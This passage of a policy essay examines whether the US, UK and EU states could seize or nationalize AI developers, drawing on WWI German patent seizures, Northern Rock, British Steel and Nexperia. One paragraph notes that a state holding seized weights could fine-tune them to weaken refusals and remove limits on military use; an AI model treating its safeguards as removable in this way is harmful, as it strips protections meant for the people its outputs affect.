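Courts would probably allow such a rule, because they give the federal government wide latitude over foreigners' access to military secrets. People who already know the secrets are a harder problem. The government could forbid them to talk and prosecute them if they did, but it would have little power over someone who had moved home to Paris or Beijing. It could instead let existing staff stay and screen only new hires. This would keep the research going, but it would leave the secrets with the people most able to take them abroad.

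Secrecy law would be even harder to use in a joint international project, because the project's members would include foreign governments. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 allowed almost no sharing of nuclear secrets with other governments, including the British, who had helped to build the bomb. If Congress copied the act for AI, it would have to include an exception for partner countries from the start. Otherwise, the law would stop the government from sharing with them the research it had brought under its control.

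## Does seizing property transfer the know-how?

A state that seized an AI developer's property would probably get a model it could run, but it might not be able to build the next one. Much of the knowledge needed for that is held by employees, who can resign. The best historical test is the US seizure of German chemical patents at the end of the First World War. American companies almost immediately gained the right to use thousands of inventions, but they spent years learning how to make them work.

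### The German chemical patents

Before the war, German companies dominated the world market for synthetic dyes and many medicines. They received 70% of the US patents on synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910, according to Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*. Congress took control of these patents in three steps:

1. The Trading with the Enemy Act of October 1917 put enemy property in the hands of an official called the Alien Property Custodian. It also let American companies use enemy patents that would help the war effort.
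2. An amendment in March 1918 let the Custodian sell the property as if he owned it.
3. Another amendment, a week before the armistice of November 1918, confiscated all enemy-owned patents.

The Custodian, A. Mitchell Palmer, also took factories. The Saturday Evening Post's *The Colors of War* (2026) describes how his agents seized Bayer's plant in Rensselaer, New York, along with the German patents for all its products. By February 1919, Palmer held enemy property worth more than $500 million.

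Palmer wanted American industry as a whole to use the chemical patents, so he didn't auction them. Under his direction, a new company called the Chemical Foundation bought them and licensed them on equal terms to American firms. It paid $271,850 in total. Time put the price at about $50 for each of some 4,800 patents. The Foundation's shareholders came from the chemical and dye industries. Francis Garvan, who succeeded Palmer as Custodian and signed the patents over, was also its president.

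The government later sued to undo its own sale, alleging that manufacturers had deceived officials and conspired to get the patents for almost nothing. The Supreme Court upheld the sale in *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926). The lower courts had found no conspiracy, and the justices saw "no constitutional prohibition against confiscation of enemy properties".

The decision wouldn't help a government that wanted to acquire an American lab cheaply. The Court assumed that the Foundation had paid much less than the patents were worth, and that the price would not have been just compensation for owners who weren't enemies. The closest modern equivalent, the confiscation clause in IEEPA, also applies only to foreigners involved in hostilities against the United States.

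### How American companies learned to use them

The confiscated patents were poor instructions. At a trial in 1923, an American chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried to make a gout drug from one of them and failed. Du Pont's first batches of indigo came out green, even though the company had help from Levinstein, a British firm. Levinstein owned a confiscated German dye plant in Britain and had agreed in 1916 to share what it knew.

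Owning the machinery didn't supply the know-how either. The Winthrop Chemical Company acquired Bayer's American production equipment as well as its patents, and was supposed to make 63 drugs. But the authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors, and "nobody knew how to run the machines", according to a history that Moser and Voena quote. This is probably the closest parallel to a state that seizes an AI lab's servers but loses its engineers.

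O'Reilly (2015), reviewing Kathryn Steen's *The American Synthetic Organic Chemicals Industry*, writes that this lack of technical knowledge let Bayer, BASF and Hoechst re-enter the American market. Within a decade the Germans had recovered everything they lost in 1918. The United States did better at training its own people. Chemistry grew quickly in American universities in the 1920s, and their graduates helped companies like Du Pont become serious competitors.

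Du Pont also recruited four chemists from Bayer in 1920. Bedbrook, in *The Rise of Chemical Industry in the United States*, reports that it offered them $25,000 a year each, far above their German salaries. German authorities responded with arrest warrants for breach of contract and betrayal of trade secrets, according to a newspaper report of the time, *Germans Call for Arrest of Chemists Who Fled to America*. Dutch officials seized a trunk of documents and drawings on its way out of Germany, but two of the chemists had already reached New York, and one of them denied bringing any papers.

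Du Pont denied hiring them to reveal secrets. In a statement printed in *German Dye Tricks Baffle Americans*, it said it needed them to interpret the seized patents, many of which were incomplete or misleading. The company had an obvious motive to say this, since the other explanation was theft, but the failures with indigo and the gout drug make its account believable.

Other skilled workers were already in the United States, where German chemical companies had long employed technical and sales staff at their import agencies. When the war ruined the import business, many of them took jobs in the new domestic industry. Steen's *Confiscated commerce* treats this as an unusual case of technology transfer.

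Reproducing Germany's Haber-Bosch process took longer than one would expect from the patents alone. The process makes ammonia, used in fertilizer and explosives, from nitrogen and hydrogen under high pressure. BASF's patents carefully described the equipment, temperatures and pressures but left out details of the catalysts, which make the reaction fast enough to be useful. After the war, BASF refused to license the process.

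*First Steps* (Travis, 2021) describes how American officers visited BASF's ammonia works in 1919 and probably took catalyst samples in secret. A government laboratory in Washington then took just over five years to solve most of the technical problems. The plants that copied its design from 1924 were too small to make fertilizer economically. Du Pont became a major producer only after it acquired the rights to an Italian process in 1927, following aggressive litigation.

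Lack of know-how was only part of the reason for the delay. Travis points out that the United States had less need for synthetic ammonia than Europe did, because it could get nitrogen compounds from coking ovens and Chilean nitrate. A country that urgently needed the process might have learned it faster. But the laboratory was trying hard, and it still took half a decade with patents and probably samples to work from.

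### What the patent studies found

Moser and Voena tested whether the seizure helped American inventors in the long run. They collected 128,953 US patents in organic chemistry from 1875 to 1939 and sorted them into 7,248 narrow subclasses. In 336 of these, American companies had licensed at least one seized patent. Moser and Voena compared the change in patenting by Americans after the war in those subclasses with the change in the rest. Tariffs and better chemical education affected the whole industry, so they shouldn't explain a difference between the two groups.

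American inventors produced about 20% more patents in the subclasses with licences. The increase became statistically significant in 1927 and reached its full size in 1931. Inventors usually waited two or three years for a patent, so the largest rise in applications began six to nine years after companies took out most of the licences.

The 20% figure may partly reflect which patents companies chose to license, since they may have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and Voena checked this by using the number of seized patents available in each subclass, whether or not anyone licensed them, and still found an effect. French inventors, who couldn't get the licences, showed no similar increase. But in a narrower sample that counted only each patent's main subclass, the estimated increase was 8% and not statistically significant, although each additional licence still had a measurable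 effect.

The study also measures new inventions, which normally come after a company has learned to make the old ones. American companies were therefore selling some German dyes well before 1931. It took them a decade to get good enough to improve on those dyes, which is the equivalent of training the next model.

Du Pont's own licences were associated with about four times as many new Du Pont patents as licences held by other American firms. Du Pont chose its licences, so this doesn't prove that they caused the difference, but it suggests that companies learned mostly by using the inventions themselves. If the same is true of AI, a government that seized a model but didn't use it would learn very little from it.

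In *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*, Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2015) studied the Germans who had lost their patents. By their count, the United States confiscated 4,706 German-owned patents and licensed 1,246 of them. Afterwards, German inventors applied for about 28% more German patents in fields with licences, relative to other fields of chemistry. Some of these were low-value patents that companies may have filed for strategic reasons, but the increase was 17% among patents whose owners paid to renew them for at least five years. The increase was largest in fields that had previously had little competition.

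This is some evidence against Thierer's fear that government takeovers lead to stagnation. I would be a mistake to lean on it heavily, though.

The German companies lost patents in one foreign country but kept their laboratories, staff and other markets. A lab whose government took the whole business would keep nothing comparable. Patenting may also have been growing slightly faster in the licensed fields before 1918.

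During the Second World War, the US government seized the whole of General Aniline and Film, an American chemical and photographic company that the German combine IG Farben controlled. It kept the company for more than twenty years while a Swiss firm that claimed ownership fought the seizure in court. Because the government took over a working business with its American employees, it avoided Winthrop's problem. A state that seized an AI developer would avoid it too, as long as the employees stayed.

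### What a new owner could do with the weights

Model weights are more useful to a new owner than the German patents were. A patent describes how to make a product, and the German companies described as little as they could, whereas weights are the product itself. With the right software and enough chips, they work as well for the new owner as for the old one. For example, people all over the world run open-weight models that they had no part in training.

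A new owner could also modify the model by training it further, which takes far less computing power than creating it did and can often weaken its refusals. A government that had Claude's weights might therefore be able to remove limits on military use without Anthropic's staff, though the result could be less reliable than a version made by people who knew the model well.

A state that seizes a model's weights does not learn from them how to make a better model. jhallard writes that labs have no fixed recipe, and that their experiments often succeed for reasons nobody can explain. A rival lab can start using seized chips within weeks, but an improvement designed for one model's architecture may be hard to transfer to another.

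The table gives rough estimates of how long each asset would stay useful.

| Asset | What it lets the state do | What else the state needs | How fast it loses value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and the software to run them | Run and modify the current model | Chips and competent engineers, not necessarily the original ones | Behind the best models in about three months |
| Chips and data centres | Run any model or train a new one | Power, maintenance and often a cloud company's cooperation | Over several years |
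| Code, training data and internal records | Repeat or study earlier training runs | People who understand them, ideally the original staff | Over months, as methods change |
| Customers and the data they generate | Find and fix a model's weaknesses | A product that customers still want | As soon as customers leave |
| Staff | Build the next model | Their consent | As soon as they resign |

The estimate for weights comes from jhallard, who adds that within a year a seized model might be behind what skilled hobbyists can run at home. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate of how closely open-weight models follow the best closed ones is consistent with this. An outdated model would still be good enough for some purposes, and an army that needs reliable document translation can use one for years. Being behind matters most in cyberwarfare, where a small advantage can decide who wins.

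Seizing an AI developer would not transfer its computing suppliers' know-how. If the state took over Anthropic and moved its model off Amazon's or Google's chips, engineers might have to rewrite much of the software that makes the model run efficiently. Amazon and Google know their own hardware best, so the state would do better to keep paying them than to seize the chips and look for other experts.

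The chemical history probably makes a US takeover look harder than it would be, for two reasons. First, a lab's internal records are much more useful than a patent, because employees write them to help colleagues and not to mislead competitors. Second, the expertise missing in 1919 was mostly in Germany, whereas several American companies already know how to train leading AI models. If Anthropic's researchers left, the government could ask Google or OpenAI to take over the work.

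Most members of a joint international project wouldn't have that option. A mid-sized country that received the weights but had never trained a leading model would be in much the same position as Winthrop was with Bayer's machines. It could use the weights, but it would depend on American engineers for anything better. Pooling weights would therefore spread current capability much more evenly than the ability to develop better models.

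### Whether a state could make the staff stay

The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bans slavery and involuntary servitude, except as punishment for a crime. Congress therefore couldn't simply make it a crime for researchers to leave a nationalized lab. Under ordinary contract law, if an employee breaks a contract by leaving early, American courts may award the employer money, but they generally won't order the employee back to work. The Defense Production Act's priority power also doesn't cover employment contracts.

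Military service is the main exception, because the Supreme Court doesn't treat a draft as involuntary servitude. If Congress revived conscription, the government could try to draft AI researchers and assign them to one of its labs. This might be lawful in a war, but it would be an odd way to run a research programme, because officers could order researchers to come to work but couldn't easily tell whether they were really trying to find better training methods.

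This kind of reluctance could be a bigger problem than resignations. In jhallard's imagined takeover, the first effect is a slowdown that the government doesn't notice. People stop working late, communicate more formally and write more paperwork to protect themselves. They deliver the retrained model that officials demanded, but take twice as long as usual. Three or four senior people then leave over a month, and their teams have to reorganize without them.

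Congress could override California's rules against non-compete agreements, but such an agreement would only stop a researcher from joining a competitor after leaving her employer. She could retire, teach or start a company in another field, and the government would still lose her work.

Foreign researchers are easier to pressure because many need visas to stay in the country. jhallard suggests that the government could speed up renewals for labs that cooperate and slow them for others, or exempt some foreign staff from security clearance rules. But these measures are better at moving people between labs than at keeping them in the country. A researcher whose visa depends on working for a government lab can go home or to another country and take her experience with her. Even an exit ban like those China uses would keep her from leaving but would not make her productive.

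A nationalized lab could also lose many of its foreign staff because of security clearance rules. The United States would then repeat the mistake it made at Bayer's plant, where the authorities removed staff for being German and so lost the people who knew how to run it.

### Whether pay, patriotism or secrecy could keep them

One could reply that most researchers would stay. Nationalization might change their daily work less than outsiders expect, and they have mortgages, colleagues and projects they want to finish.

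Money worked for Du Pont. A government would probably have to offer large bonuses to people who stayed for two years, because seizing the company could wipe out the shares that make up much of their pay. But jhallard says a surprising number of core researchers are already worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so they care more about the mission and the problems they work on than about money. Money also doesn't always buy a working team. Meta hired top researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but when jhallard wrote in 2026, Meta still hadn't rejoined the leading American labs.

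Whether patriotism would persuade researchers to stay would depend heavily on why the government acted. In a war, or after a model had caused a disaster, many might see staying as their duty. They would be much less likely to feel that way after a takeover that began as an argument over contract terms. Most Manhattan Project scientists wanted to beat Nazi Germany to the bomb, and the government had not recruited them by seizing their employers.

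The same motives could help an international project. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because of disagreements about safety, and some of Anthropic's employees might rather work for a multinational body with a safety mission than for the Defense Department. If so, a government that planned to hand a lab over to such a body should say so early, because the staff may judge the takeover by its intended outcome.

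Secrecy duties would discourage researchers from leaving, because a researcher who couldn't legally use what she knew about training methods would be worth less to a rival. The duties could also protect the government's lead if she left anyway. But they would be difficult to enforce, since former employees can rely on general skills without revealing any particular secret. The prospect of lifelong restrictions could also put off people the lab needed to hire.

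A government that waits might not need to solve the problem of transferring know-how, because labs are trying to automate as much of their research as they can. jhallard expects support and finance jobs to shrink first, followed by software engineering, and doesn't know whether the core researchers will be next. If they are, the model would hold much of the know-how, and a state that seized the weights and chips would get most of what it needed to continue the research. But waiting has a serious drawback for supporters of an international project, many of whom want to control AI development before AI can carry it out by itself.

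## Can the United Kingdom nationalize an AI developer?

In theory, the United Kingdom could nationalize an AI developer more easily than the United States could. Parliament can pass an Act in one day to take a British company from its owners, and no court can strike the Act down. But Google DeepMind, the leading lab based in Britain, belongs to an American company, and a British statute would probably miss much of what makes the lab valuable.

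### Why an Act of Parliament is enough

The UK Parliament is sovereign, so it can in principle make any law. That includes laws that force the transfer of assets or cancel existing contracts, according to the Institute for Government's *What are the legal aspects of nationalisation?* The UK has no equivalent of the US Takings Clause that a judge could use to invalidate a statute.

Parliament has retrospectively cancelled a company's right to compensation. British forces destroyed the Burmah Oil Company's installations in 1942 to keep them from the Japanese army, and Britain's highest court decided in 1964 that the Crown owed the company compensation. Parliament then passed the War Damage Act 1965, which cancelled the debt.

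The United Kingdom would probably hesitate to nationalize an AI developer today because of the Human Rights Act 1998. Under the Act, judges can declare a statute incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects property among other things. The statute stays in force, but ministers come under pressure to change it. If they don't, the developer's owners can take the United Kingdom to the European Court of Human Rights, which can award them money years later.

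Courts have more power over ministers than over Parliament. An emergency Act often leaves details, such as which assets to transfer and how to compensate the owners, to ministers' regulations. The Institute for Government notes that judges can review these regulations for irrationality, unfair procedure or going beyond the Act. A government that feared an injunction would do better to put the transfer in the Act itself.

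Parliament can name a company in a nationalization bill, but a bill that treats one company differently from others of its kind may count as "hybrid", which lets the people affected petition a committee and slows the bill's passage. In 1976 the Speaker ruled that a bill to nationalize the aircraft and shipbuilding industries was probably hybrid, and the Commons had to vote to suspend its own rules. Governments usually avoid the problem by defining a category of companies instead. An Act covering any British company that trains models above a certain amount of computing power might apply only to DeepMind without naming it.

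### Northern Rock and the price of a failed bank

Northern Rock, the fifth largest mortgage lender in the United Kingdom, depended on borrowing from financial markets that froze in August 2007. After the BBC reported that the bank had asked for official support, customers withdrew about £4.45 billion in four days. The Bank of England eventually lent it more than £20 billion, according to the High Court's *SRM Global Master Fund Lp & Ors* (2009).

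The Banking (Special Provisions) Act 2008 became law on 21 February 2008, and the Treasury nationalized Northern Rock the next day. The Act let the Treasury take the shares or property of a British bank if doing so appeared desirable to counter a serious threat to financial stability, or to protect the public interest where the Treasury had already given the bank financial help.

Parliament also decided much of the price in advance. The valuer had to make three assumptions, the first two of which come from section 5 of the Act:

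1. The Bank of England and the Treasury had withdrawn all their financial assistance.
2. They would provide none in future, apart from the Bank's ordinary market operations.
3. Northern Rock was not a going concern.

The shareholders answered that Northern Rock was still operating, with a strong mortgage book and more assets than debts. But the valuer put the shares at nil, according to the Upper Tribunal's *Northern Rock Applicants v Andrew Caldwell and HM Treasury*. According to Inner Temple Library's summary, *Northern Rock Applicants v Caldwell and another* (2011), the tribunal read the first assumption to mean that the valuer had to suppose Northern Rock had sold assets just before nationalization and repaid the money. A bank that had to sell tens of billions of pounds of mortgages at once during a credit crisis would have got very poor prices.

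### What the European Convention requires

Article 1 of the Convention's first protocol lets a state deprive people of their possessions only in the public interest and under conditions set by law. It doesn't mention compensation, so the Strasbourg court worked out the compensation standard for nationalization in *Lithgow v. United Kingdom* (1986), a case about aircraft and shipbuilding companies nationalized under a 1977 Act.

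The Act based compensation on what the companies' shares would have been worth on the stock market between September 1973 and February 1974. Some of the companies had grown a lot by 1977, and inflation had been severe, so their former owners thought they had received a fraction of the real value. The court ruled against them. It held that a state must normally pay an amount reasonably related to the value of what it takes, but that the Convention doesn't always guarantee full market value. A legislature that nationalizes an industry has wide discretion over the terms, and the court will accept its judgment unless that judgment is manifestly without reasonable foundation.

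This is a lower standard than just compensation in the United States, but compensation "reasonably related" to value normally requires some payment, so the Northern Rock shareholders' case looked reasonable. They challenged only the assumptions behind the price, not the nationalization itself. The High Court rejected their claim in February 2009, and the Court of Appeal agreed later that year. In *Grainger v. United Kingdom* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights dismissed a complaint by small shareholders as manifestly ill-founded.

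The main reason was that the Bank of England lends in a crisis to protect the financial system, not a bank's owners. The High Court relied on a 1993 lecture by Eddie George, then the Bank's governor, who said that shareholders of a rescued bank should "expect to be penalised". The shareholders had no right to public support, so they had no right to any value Northern Rock had only because of that support. Paying them for that value would also have encouraged other banks to take risks, expecting a rescue.

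UKSA's *A reminder on the NR Campaign* (2021), from a group that represents private shareholders, objects that the Treasury's own adviser, Goldman Sachs, had recently valued Northern Rock at £2.8 billion. It also attributes the Strasbourg result to Britain's lack of a special legal regime for failing banks in 2008. UKSA has an obvious interest, but it is right that the decision concerned an unusual situation. The courts let Parliament exclude value that the state had supplied, but did not rule that it could take a healthy company for nothing.

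### British Steel: control first, ownership later

British Steel's works at Scunthorpe are the last in the country that make steel from raw materials. The Chinese company Jingye bought the business in 2020 for about £53 million, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese owner of British Steel seeks compensation after state takeover* (2026). In 2025, fearing that Jingye would close the blast furnaces, the government recalled Parliament from its Easter break. Both Houses passed an emergency bill in one day, at the first such Saturday sitting in more than 40 years, according to Newsio's *Emergency bill to protect British Steel becomes law* (2025).

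The *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* left Jingye as the owner but gave the business secretary remarkable control:

- The secretary could direct the company to use particular assets, sign or cancel contracts, make payments, appoint officers and stay out of insolvency proceedings.
- If the company disobeyed, or seemed likely to, the secretary could enter the site and do anything the company could have done to keep the assets in safe use. The company was then treated as having done it.
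- Managers who disobeyed without a reasonable excuse risked two years in prison. A parent company that deliberately got in the way also committed an offence.
- The government could recover its expenses from the company or others in its corporate group.

UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Bill* contains no duty to compensate the owners. Ministers could create a compensation scheme if they chose to.

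These powers kept the furnaces running at public expense. By May 2026 the government had provided about £484 million for raw materials, salaries and similar costs, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 14th May 2026* (2026). In June a minister told the House of Lords that the 2025 powers weren't flexible enough for long-term restructuring and investment, and that ministers had tried and failed to buy the company on acceptable terms, according to Westminster Brief's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill* (2026).

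A second law, the *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026*, received royal assent on 15 July, two months after the government introduced it. Ministers modelled it on the Banking Act 2009, the permanent successor to the Northern Rock law. Its main powers expire after two years, and Eurometal's *UK nationalisation bill heads for final Commons consideration* reports that both Houses must approve any extension.

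The government took over British Steel almost immediately, outside working hours. According to Westminster Brief's *British Steel* (2026), the regulations came into force before ministers had laid them before Parliament, and a minister apologized for this the next morning. The minister cited commercial and diplomatic sensitivities and the need to keep the works operating. The title of the British Steel Limited Property Transfer Regulations 2026 suggests that the government took the company's property, not its shares.

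Jingye and the government still disagree widely about compensation. The minister said in July that an independent valuer would decide the amount, and that it "could be nil". Ministers can cite the company's losses and the public money that kept it running to argue for a low figure. Parliament also amended the bill to require the valuer to account for environmental and safety liabilities, which could be large at an old steelworks.

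Jingye replies that it rescued British Steel when it was failing and invested heavily in it. Global Times' *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization* (2026) reports that Jingye called the government's offer "virtually zero" and had opened consultations under an investment treaty between Britain and China. In July, Jingye Steel (2026) also threatened legal action against the officials involved. *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international investment* (Arnoldi, 2026) reports that Jingye was still demanding payment in late August.

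Unlike Northern Rock's shareholders, Jingye is protected by an investment treaty. Parliament can tell British courts how to value a company, but it can't change Britain's obligations to China, and arbitrators under an investment treaty may apply a more generous standard than the Strasbourg court does. Under *Lithgow*, foreign owners are also better protected than British ones, because the Convention's reference to international law on takings covers only foreigners. The valuation assumptions in a British statute might therefore not determine how much Britain owes an AI developer's overseas investors.

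### Powers that need no new Act

The strongest existing power is in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It lets the government make emergency regulations with almost the force of an Act of Parliament, including regulations to requisition or confiscate property "with or without compensation". The government can use this power only when an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security is under way or about to happen. A model that was attacking hospitals or the power grid would surely qualify, but general worry about what the next model might do probably wouldn't.

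The regulations must also be proportionate and urgently needed because existing law may be inadequate. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though the government can make new ones. Courts can quash them for breaching Convention rights, which they can't do to an Act. The government didn't use these powers even during the coronavirus pandemic. They would suit an emergency shutdown or the seizure of a dangerous model much better than a permanent takeover. Since Parliament can pass an ordinary bill in a day, ministers would have little reason to use them to nationalize a developer.

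The National Security and Investment Act 2021, by contrast, depends on a change of control. Ministers can review a deal in which someone acquires a large enough stake in a company or gains control of certain assets, and can block the deal, attach conditions or undo it. AI is one of 17 sectors in which buyers must notify the government of many such deals. In 2022 ministers used the Act to make the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia sell most of its stake in a Welsh chip factory, but the government did not take ownership of the factory.

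Ministers can't use the National Security and Investment Act 2021 to review Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, because the Act doesn't reach deals completed before 12 November 2020. They might be able to review a transfer of models out of Google's British company, since the Act also covers assets such as source code, algorithms and trade secrets. Google could argue that its American companies already controlled the models, so nobody had acquired anything.

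The Crown use provisions of the Patents Act 1977 let the government use a patented invention without the owner's consent if it pays, much as section 1498 does in the United States. These provisions don't let it make DeepMind hand over unpublished methods or weights. They cover "services of the Crown", which include supplying an allied government for its defence under an agreement with Britain, so they could be useful in a joint military project.

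### What Britain could take from Google DeepMind

DeepMind began in London in 2010 and still has its headquarters there. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, a research team based mainly in California, and the combined lab develops Google's Gemini models. A British takeover would therefore split an organization that works across borders.

| Part of the lab | What a British Act could reach | What would stay with Google |
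|---|---|---|
| Company | Shares in the British company and the rights it holds | The American parent and its other companies |
| Staff | Employment contracts in Britain | Staff in California and elsewhere |
| Premises | London offices and Google's data centres in Britain | Data centres abroad |
| Weights and code | Copies on British servers, and rights the British company owns | Copies abroad, passwords and encryption keys |
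| Computing power | Chips in Britain | Most of Google's chips and its future supply |

Whether nationalization would give the UK the rights to Gemini depends largely on contracts within Google's parent company, Alphabet. The British company has earned most of its income by doing research for the rest of the group, and companies that do this often don't own what they invent. If an American company owns the rights, taking every share in the British one wouldn't transfer them. Even the 2008 banking law had a similar limit, since it excluded banks not formed under UK law.

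Parliament could pass an Act declaring that the government owned the developer's weights wherever they were stored, and British judges would have to apply it. American courts wouldn't apply it to weights stored in the United States, because they generally refuse to enforce a foreign government's confiscation of property there.

Taking shares might work better than taking property for securing assets abroad, because the company stays the same legal person and its new directors can go to a foreign court to claim what already belongs to it. In 1986 Britain's highest court let the sherry company Williams & Humbert sue for its trademarks after Spain had expropriated the group that owned it. An American court might be less willing to allow such a claim, and the approach would help only with assets that the British company already owned.

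#### Getting hold of the model

Suppose a copy of Gemini's weights is on Google's servers near London. Google could probably delete it from California in minutes, so the government would need to secure it first. Parliament took two months to pass the 2026 steel law. Even a bill passed in one day would give Google several hours' notice, which would matter little for a blast furnace but would probably be enough time to delete the weights.

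The government could ask a court for an urgent order to preserve the weights, or use emergency regulations if the situation was serious enough. An AI version of the 2025 steel law could make it a crime for other companies in the group to obstruct a minister. Google would have reason to take that seriously, because courts could fine its large British business. But prosecutors would struggle to bring to trial an engineer in California who had followed the parent company's orders.

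Control of the British company's systems might also be of little use. A minister could exercise every right that its managers had, including the right to log in, but if the managers' access depended on permission from Google's American staff, the minister's would too. During the debate on British Steel, a Liberal Democrat MP said that "Owning a steel company is not the same as having steel capability", and this applies even more to a research office whose computers are mostly elsewhere.

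#### Keeping the researchers

DeepMind's researchers in London are probably the most valuable part of the lab that Britain could reach. The Institute for Government says a nationalization law has to settle, among other things, the transfer of staff to a new public employer. Under ordinary British rules, employees can refuse such a transfer, though refusing ends their job, and courts can't order anyone to work. Parliament could change these rules, but the European Convention on Human Rights forbids forced labour.

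English courts, unlike California's, enforce non-compete clauses if they are reasonable, so a state-owned DeepMind might stop some departing researchers from joining Google for several months, though it would still lose their work. Good salaries and a large supply of chips would probably keep more researchers, but Britain would have to get the chips from a supplier other than Google.

#### Paying for it

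The government couldn't rely on the Northern Rock cases to get DeepMind for nothing, because DeepMind doesn't depend on public loans. But Parliament might try a similar method by telling the valuer to assume that Alphabet had stopped funding research, which would leave the British company with high costs and hardly any customers. Google would reply that *Northern Rock* let the state disregard its own money, not the owner's. That is a good answer, but the government could fairly say that a research company cut off from its parent is worth much less even without that instruction to the valuer.

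Google probably could not bring a claim under an investment treaty, because Britain and the United States have never agreed one that lets companies do so. It could go to the British courts and then to the European Court of Human Rights, which also hears complaints from foreign companies. But its best protection would be the US government, which could impose tariffs, or use the export powers it used against Anthropic to stop Google from sending weights and chips to a nationalized DeepMind. Britain would therefore gain the most from a takeover if the United States supported it, but in that case it would be simpler for the US government to negotiate with Google directly.

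## Can European Union states take over AI developers?

France, Germany and the Netherlands could each take some control of a technology company on their own territory, and France could do the most to an AI developer. In 2025 the Dutch government tried to take similar control of Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen that the Chinese company Wingtech has owned since 2019. The government kept Wingtech from controlling the headquarters, but the Chinese part of the business broke away.

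### The Dutch order over Nexperia

On 18 September 2025, the Dutch economics ministry received the first reports that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving money, technology and patents to a foreign company he controlled. There were also advanced plans to close or shrink Nexperia's European sites, according to a timeline the minister sent to parliament (Karremans (2025), in *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*). Twelve days later, the minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 emergency law that no minister had used before.

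The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that the order forbade changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities or personnel for a year. According to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025), the minister could block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia's future as a European business. Ordinary production could continue. In the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), the minister insisted that the state was not taking over the company and was acting only as a supervisor.

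The original law, Staatsblad's *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (1952), supports that description. It lets ministers order whoever holds goods to leave them unchanged, change them in a specified way, maintain them, or avoid using them up. The state must compensate holders for any damage. "Goods" includes intangible property, which the government added to make the law as broad as possible. But according to the government's explanation to parliament, the Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van Toelichting*, an order transfers no rights to the state and can't make anyone process the goods.

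Model weights would probably count as intangible goods. A minister could forbid a lab to delete its weights or move them abroad, and could perhaps order it to place a copy on a Dutch server, since the law covers changes to where goods are kept. But the minister probably couldn't order the lab to train a new model, and wouldn't own the copy. The law is useful for preventing a developer from leaving, but it gives the state little to contribute to a joint project.

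It isn't clear that the law covered Nexperia's situation. It applies to war, the threat of war and related "extraordinary circumstances", a term it doesn't define. The ministry was trying to prevent a shortage in some future emergency, and Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold* argues that this stretches the term's traditional meaning. The same doubt would arise if a minister used the law for fear of losing an AI developer.

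### How the company split

The day after the order, several Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes, to investigate the company. The court suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a decisive vote, and put all but one of the shares under an administrator. The Dutch government took part in the case to explain its order, but its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025) says the government had no role in suspending Zhang.

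In February 2026 the court kept these measures and ordered a full investigation. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* explains that Wingtech's subsidiary Yuching still owns the shares but has temporarily lost its voting majority. The court added that the minister's order played no part in its decision.

The court measures took more control from Wingtech than the minister's order did, because they changed who ran the company. But a government couldn't rely on this method to take over a lab. Dutch law lets a public prosecutor request such an investigation in the public interest, but the court must find good reasons to doubt that the company is properly run. A well-managed lab's refusal to join an international project wouldn't meet that test. The people the court appoints must also act in the company's interest, which may differ from the government's.

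China responded on 4 October by requiring export licences for chips from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Nexperia makes most of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain, then ships them to Asia, where other plants cut them into chips, package them and test them. About 70% of its shipments came from one plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). The licence requirement caused shortages that stopped production at some of Nexperia's customers.

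On 19 November, after China began to approve exports again, the minister suspended his order. He said the court's measures made him more confident that doing so was safe. Nexperia still had to tell him if it moved equipment or knowledge between its sites. An earlier letter from the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs had limited the order to a year, so it would have ended by 30 September 2026 unless the minister renewed it.

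Nexperia remained split after the suspension. Its headquarters had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, and the Chinese unit's chief executive said the unit had also lost access to head office data. *Nexperia China meldet Durchbruch nach niederländischem Lieferstopp* (任, 2026), an article for a Chinese state news site, reports that the unit found Chinese wafer suppliers and built almost entirely local production in less than 11 months. This is the unit's own account, and it has customers to reassure, but Nexperia's Dutch managers also accept that the Chinese subsidiaries now operate separately.

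Both sides have gone to court:

- Wingtech sued in China under a 2021 law that lets Chinese companies claim damages from anyone who carries out "discriminatory restrictive measures" by a foreign state, according to Orrick's *China’s Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026).
- A Chinese court froze 2.14 billion yuan ($318 million) of assets belonging to Nexperia and the Dutch equipment maker ITEC (China Daily's *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court* (2026)).
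- Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three others for allegedly building a rival supply chain, reports Li (2026), in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*.

On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in China and stop obstructing Nexperia's business, with fines of up to €300 million in total. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the officials running Nexperia may now look for investors, perhaps for a majority stake. Wingtech says the officials proposed leaving it the Chinese companies and selling control of the rest. They deny trying to expropriate Wingtech or currently preparing to sell a majority stake. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia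 dispute* (2026).

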